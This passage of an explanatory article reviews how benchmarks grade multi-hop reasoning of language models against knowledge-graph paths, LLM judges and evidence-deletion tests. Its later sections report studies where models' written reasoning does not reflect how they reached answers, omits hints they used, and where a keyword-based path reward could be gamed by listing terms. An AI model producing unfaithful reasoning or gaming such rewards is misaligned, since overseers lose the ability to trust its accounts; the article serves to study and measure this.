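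Freebase has about 126 million triples, but Nguyen and colleagues kept only the facts that the questions' own SPARQL queries return. A true statement off the intended path may also have no matching triple, even if Freebase contains one.

In another example, a true step failed. The question is where the writer who published *The Story of My Life* died. The model correctly identified Helen Keller and wrote that she died in Connecticut. The stored answer is Easton, a town in Connecticut, so the step was true, though it may have been too vague as an answer. The closest triple scored only 0.57, so the program recorded an error in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

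The program can also be too lenient. In a question about where Rihanna was raised, a model wrote that she was raised in Barbados, and the program matched this to a triple that gives her nationality. The paper lists the reasoning as correct, although the triple doesn't support the statement.

### Whether larger models have larger gaps

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answers and reasoning widens as models get larger, and suggest that large models may know the answers without reasoning. Their CWQ results don't support this. ChatGPT, which they treat as the largest model, has the second-smallest gap. Vicuna 33B, in the middle of the size range, has the largest. The only two models from the same family, Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B, have almost identical gaps.

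A gap in percentage points is also a poor way to compare the models, because a model with few correct answers can't have a large gap. Dividing the reasoning score by the answer score avoids this problem. On CWQ, this ratio is highest for ChatGPT, the largest model, at 74%. It is between 60% and 69% for four of the others and 36% for Vicuna.

On GrailQA, the gap between answer and reasoning scores mostly grows with model size because larger models answer more questions correctly. Every model's reasoning score there is so close to zero that the gap nearly equals the answer score.

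### Reasoning scores below 5%

ChatGPT's reasoning passed the program's check for about three-quarters of its correct answers on CWQ, but for less than a fifth of them on GrailQA. The models may have guessed most of the GrailQA answers, or learned them without learning the steps. The program may also have failed to recognise sound reasoning.

GrailQA has more long questions, but only 16% of its questions in the test have three or more hops, so chain length is unlikely to explain most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that only 30% of a small GrailQA sample had a correct stored answer. Wrong answer keys would lower the answer scores, but they probably don't explain why so few of the accepted answers have acceptable reasoning.

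The matching procedure seems a more likely cause. The program turns a triple into a sentence by joining its subject, relation and object, and Freebase's relations have names such as "location.country.administrative_divisions". The further such a name is from ordinary English, the lower the sentence's similarity to a step that expresses the same fact. If GrailQA's relations are more technical than CWQ's, many of its true steps would fall below the 0.7 threshold used for both sets.

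Nguyen and colleagues report that most failures on both sets were factual errors, but they count any step without a close enough triple as a factual error. The human check covered only CWQ, so nobody has shown that the program works on GrailQA. Until someone reads a sample of the responses, the scores below 5% suggest a problem with the measure more than a near-total failure to reason.

### Different checks on the same explanation

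Suppose a model has to say whether the director of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* was born in the 1950s. It writes that Chris Columbus directed the film and was born in 1955, so the answer is yes. The answer and the director are right, but the birth year should be 1958. The table shows how different checks would treat this response.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
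| Answer only | "yes" | pass |
| Keyword, director only | "Chris Columbus" | pass |
| Keyword for every hop | "Chris Columbus" and "1958" | fail |
| Path, exact match | an identical triple for each step | fail |
| Path, similarity | a triple that scores at least 0.7 for each step | probably pass |
| LLM judge with the stored facts | any conflict with those facts | fail, if the judge notices |

The similarity check would probably pass the response because the wrong year resembles the right one. Suppose the step and the stored triple have a similarity of 0.9. The subject matches fully, and "1955" and "1958" share three of four digits, so the object match is 0.75. The score is then (0.9 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.88, well above the threshold. A path check that doesn't compare numbers and dates exactly can therefore miss an error that a keyword search finds.

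The stricter checks can make the opposite mistake and reject sound reasoning. If the model had written that Columbus was 43 when the film came out in 2001, its reasoning would have been sound, but a search for "1958" or for a birth-year triple would have found nothing. An LLM judge could subtract 43 from 2001 to get 1958, and could also recognise a sound path that the builder hadn't thought of.

However, LLM judges make more mistakes on reasoning than on short answers. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025), people sorted models' explanations into seven categories, such as "fully correct" or "correct but followed by irrelevant steps". An LLM judge counted the same number of hops as the annotators in 74% of cases and chose the same category in 50% to 75%, depending on the dataset. Sun and colleagues agreed with their judge on 98% of short answers. The comparison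 is somewhat unfair because sorting explanations into seven categories is harder than a pass-or-fail decision, but a builder can't assume that a judge that grades answers well will also grade steps well.

The human annotations in the same study also suggest that the problem with reasoning is smaller than Nguyen and colleagues found. Across three multi-hop datasets, nearly all correct answers came with fully correct steps. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three, where its answers were very accurate but its reasoning was much less so.

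The models were newer and were given the relevant documents, so they could copy intermediate facts instead of recalling them. The annotators could also recognise a correct step however it was worded. Both differences would reduce the gap, and the study can't separate their effects.

### Saving the steps when writing the question

The builder of a benchmark can save the triples behind each question and use them as an answer key for the reasoning steps. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes doing this for 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Ho and colleagues made from Wikidata and Wikipedia. It converts each question's evidence triples into required steps and measures what share of them each of nine models, including GPT-5, recovers. It also calculates an F1 score for the steps, which penalises extra ones.

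Gu and colleagues instead ask about each step as a separate question, so no program has to interpret an explanation. They started from two-hop questions in MuSiQue, extended them with triples from Wikidata5M, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 combine the facts into four-hop questions. One question describes a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. To identify it, a model has to:

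1. name the author (Bernard Shaw)
2. name Shaw's country of citizenship (Ireland)
3. calculate how many committees of three people a group of seven can form (35)
4. find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael)

GPT-5.4 got 85.6%, 87.0% and 84.8% of the first three steps right, but only 66.1% of the last, even though each question gave the correct answers to the earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did almost as badly on the last step. Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in combining facts, but the last step may just be a harder question, since in this example it needs both arithmetic and a founding date. When models had to rely on their own earlier answers, their average error rate on the last step was 33.0%, only 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct answers.

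A different comparison gives better evidence that models have trouble combining facts. When models answered all four steps correctly as separate questions, they still got only about 60% of the complete questions right if they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out added 21.9 points, but it added nothing when they had got three of the four steps wrong. Written reasoning apparently helps a model use facts it already has, and testing the steps separately can show whether it has them.

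Good answer keys for the steps took a lot of work. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions, about 15 minutes each, and kept 967. The graph supplied many of the facts, but people still had to verify each sub-question and its answer.

### Using paths to train models

Researchers have also begun to use graph paths as a reward in training, which requires a check cheap enough to run on every response. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions generated from a medical graph. It received 0.1 points for a correct answer and lost 1 point for a wrong one. It could also earn up to 1.5 points for reasoning that mentioned the entities on the stored path:

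coverage = path words found in the reasoning / all path words

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two path words appear

For example, if the entities on the path contain eight different words and the reasoning includes six of them, coverage is 0.75 and the path reward is 1.2. A further penalty discourages repetition. Although the reward comes from a graph, it resembles ERBench's keyword check applied to every entity on the path. It doesn't account for the relations between entities, so "the drug causes the disease" and "the drug treats the disease" would receive the same reward.

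The formula can also score a wrong answer above a correct one. A wrong answer whose reasoning contains every path word scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a correct answer whose reasoning uses other words scores 0.1. Two similar projects, *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) and *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), avoid this by giving the path reward only when the answer is correct. The second also limits the path reward to 0.8 points, against 1 point for a correct answer. A model could still learn to list relevant terms alongside correct answers.

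Training with the path reward improved answers. Kansal and Jha's model scored 83.6% on a test of 3,675 medical questions, compared with 76.0% for a version that learned only by imitating worked solutions. The advantage was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither version had trained on chains of more than three hops. The test questions came from the same graph as the training questions, which probably helps explain why the model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest ones. All these scores are for multiple-choice answers, so they don't show whether the written steps became more accurate.

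### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if it forms a valid path in the graph and ends at the right answer. Other researchers use the word for reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model recalls the answer directly and then writes a correct path to it, its explanation is faithful only in the first sense.

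Models can answer some multi-hop questions without writing any steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

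Some correct answers come from shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" without working out the year, because that name often appears near Johansson's. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text.

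Experiments with more control over the facts give mixed results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, which rules out such shortcuts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability barely appears in models with 8 billion parameters. It seems to be much stronger in the largest recent models, so they are less likely to have needed a written step.

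*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it writes. It compared the probes with a second language model that could read only the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, the predictions of the probes and the second model improved at a more similar pace, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

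Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models early, once a probe could predict the answer with high confidence. This cut the text by 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer was easier to predict early in larger models. Questions about directors and birthplaces probably resemble the recall questions more than the science questions. If so, much of the reasoning that a graph or database benchmark would grade comes after the model has settled on an answer.

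*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from decisions about whether to use a tool. The researchers could sometimes predict these decisions before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal activity to push it towards the opposite decision, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to use a tool is different from recalling a fact, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible explanation for a decision that the researchers caused.

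Researchers at Anthropic used a simpler method: they added a hint about the answer to a question and checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their reasoning. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A comment on the paper objects that using a hint takes so little thought that a model doesn't need to write it down. On harder problems, it may have to write the steps that matter. That fits the difference between recall and science questions, but each step in a factual benchmark is easy, so models may still leave steps out of their written reasoning.

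A model's training method may affect how faithfully it reasons more than its size does. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 models in which the rate of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In that test, training predicted the rate better than the number of parameters did. The paper also cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

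An explanation that passes a keyword or path check therefore shows that the model can produce intermediate facts that match the stored ones. This is useful in a test of factual knowledge, because a model that can name the director and the birth year is unlikely to have guessed "yes". But passing the check doesn't show that the model used those facts to reach its answer.

### Testing whether a step matters

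To find out whether an answer depends on a step, researchers can remove the evidence for that step and ask again. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, did this with multi-hop questions that come with supporting passages. They took the questions that a model answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, and calculated how often the model then failed:

necessity rate = deletions that led to a wrong answer / all deletions

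They average this over questions so that longer chains don't count for more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the necessity rate averaged only 17.0% for three models from 2026. Accuracy fell from 88.6% with all the evidence to 74.5% with one hop missing, but was 89.1% when they instead deleted a similar amount of unrelated text. The necessity rate was 16.6% on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue.

Tao and colleagues describe three ways a model can get around a missing step. It can remember the answer, find it through other evidence in the text, or pick up on a surface cue. But a low necessity rate doesn't prove that the model skipped the step. If someone deletes the passage that names the director of a Harry Potter film, a model may remember the name and still complete both intended hops, with one fact from memory and one from the text.

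To prevent this, Tao and colleagues rewrote the questions with invented people and things, and added false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are in different museums. A model that only looks for a museum can't tell which one is right, and it can't have memorized the answer because Evan Hale doesn't exist. On the rewritten MuSiQue questions, the average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while models given all the evidence still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were answers that the false trails led to.

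A builder could generate such questions from an invented graph or an invented database, since either can store the son, the nephew and both museums. But the method only works if the model reads the facts in the prompt. If a test measures what a model remembers about real films, the builder can't delete a fact from the model's memory the way they can delete one from a prompt.

Another option is to have the model write a query, which a program then runs. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests models on its 150 questions both this way and by having them answer directly. The benchmark grades both by comparing the answers with a stored list, but the query also gives a complete record of the steps that actually produced the answer. A faulty query can still return the right answer by luck, so the query would need to be graded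 too. Such a test would also measure how well the model translates a question into SPARQL or SQL, because the facts come from the store and not from the model's memory.
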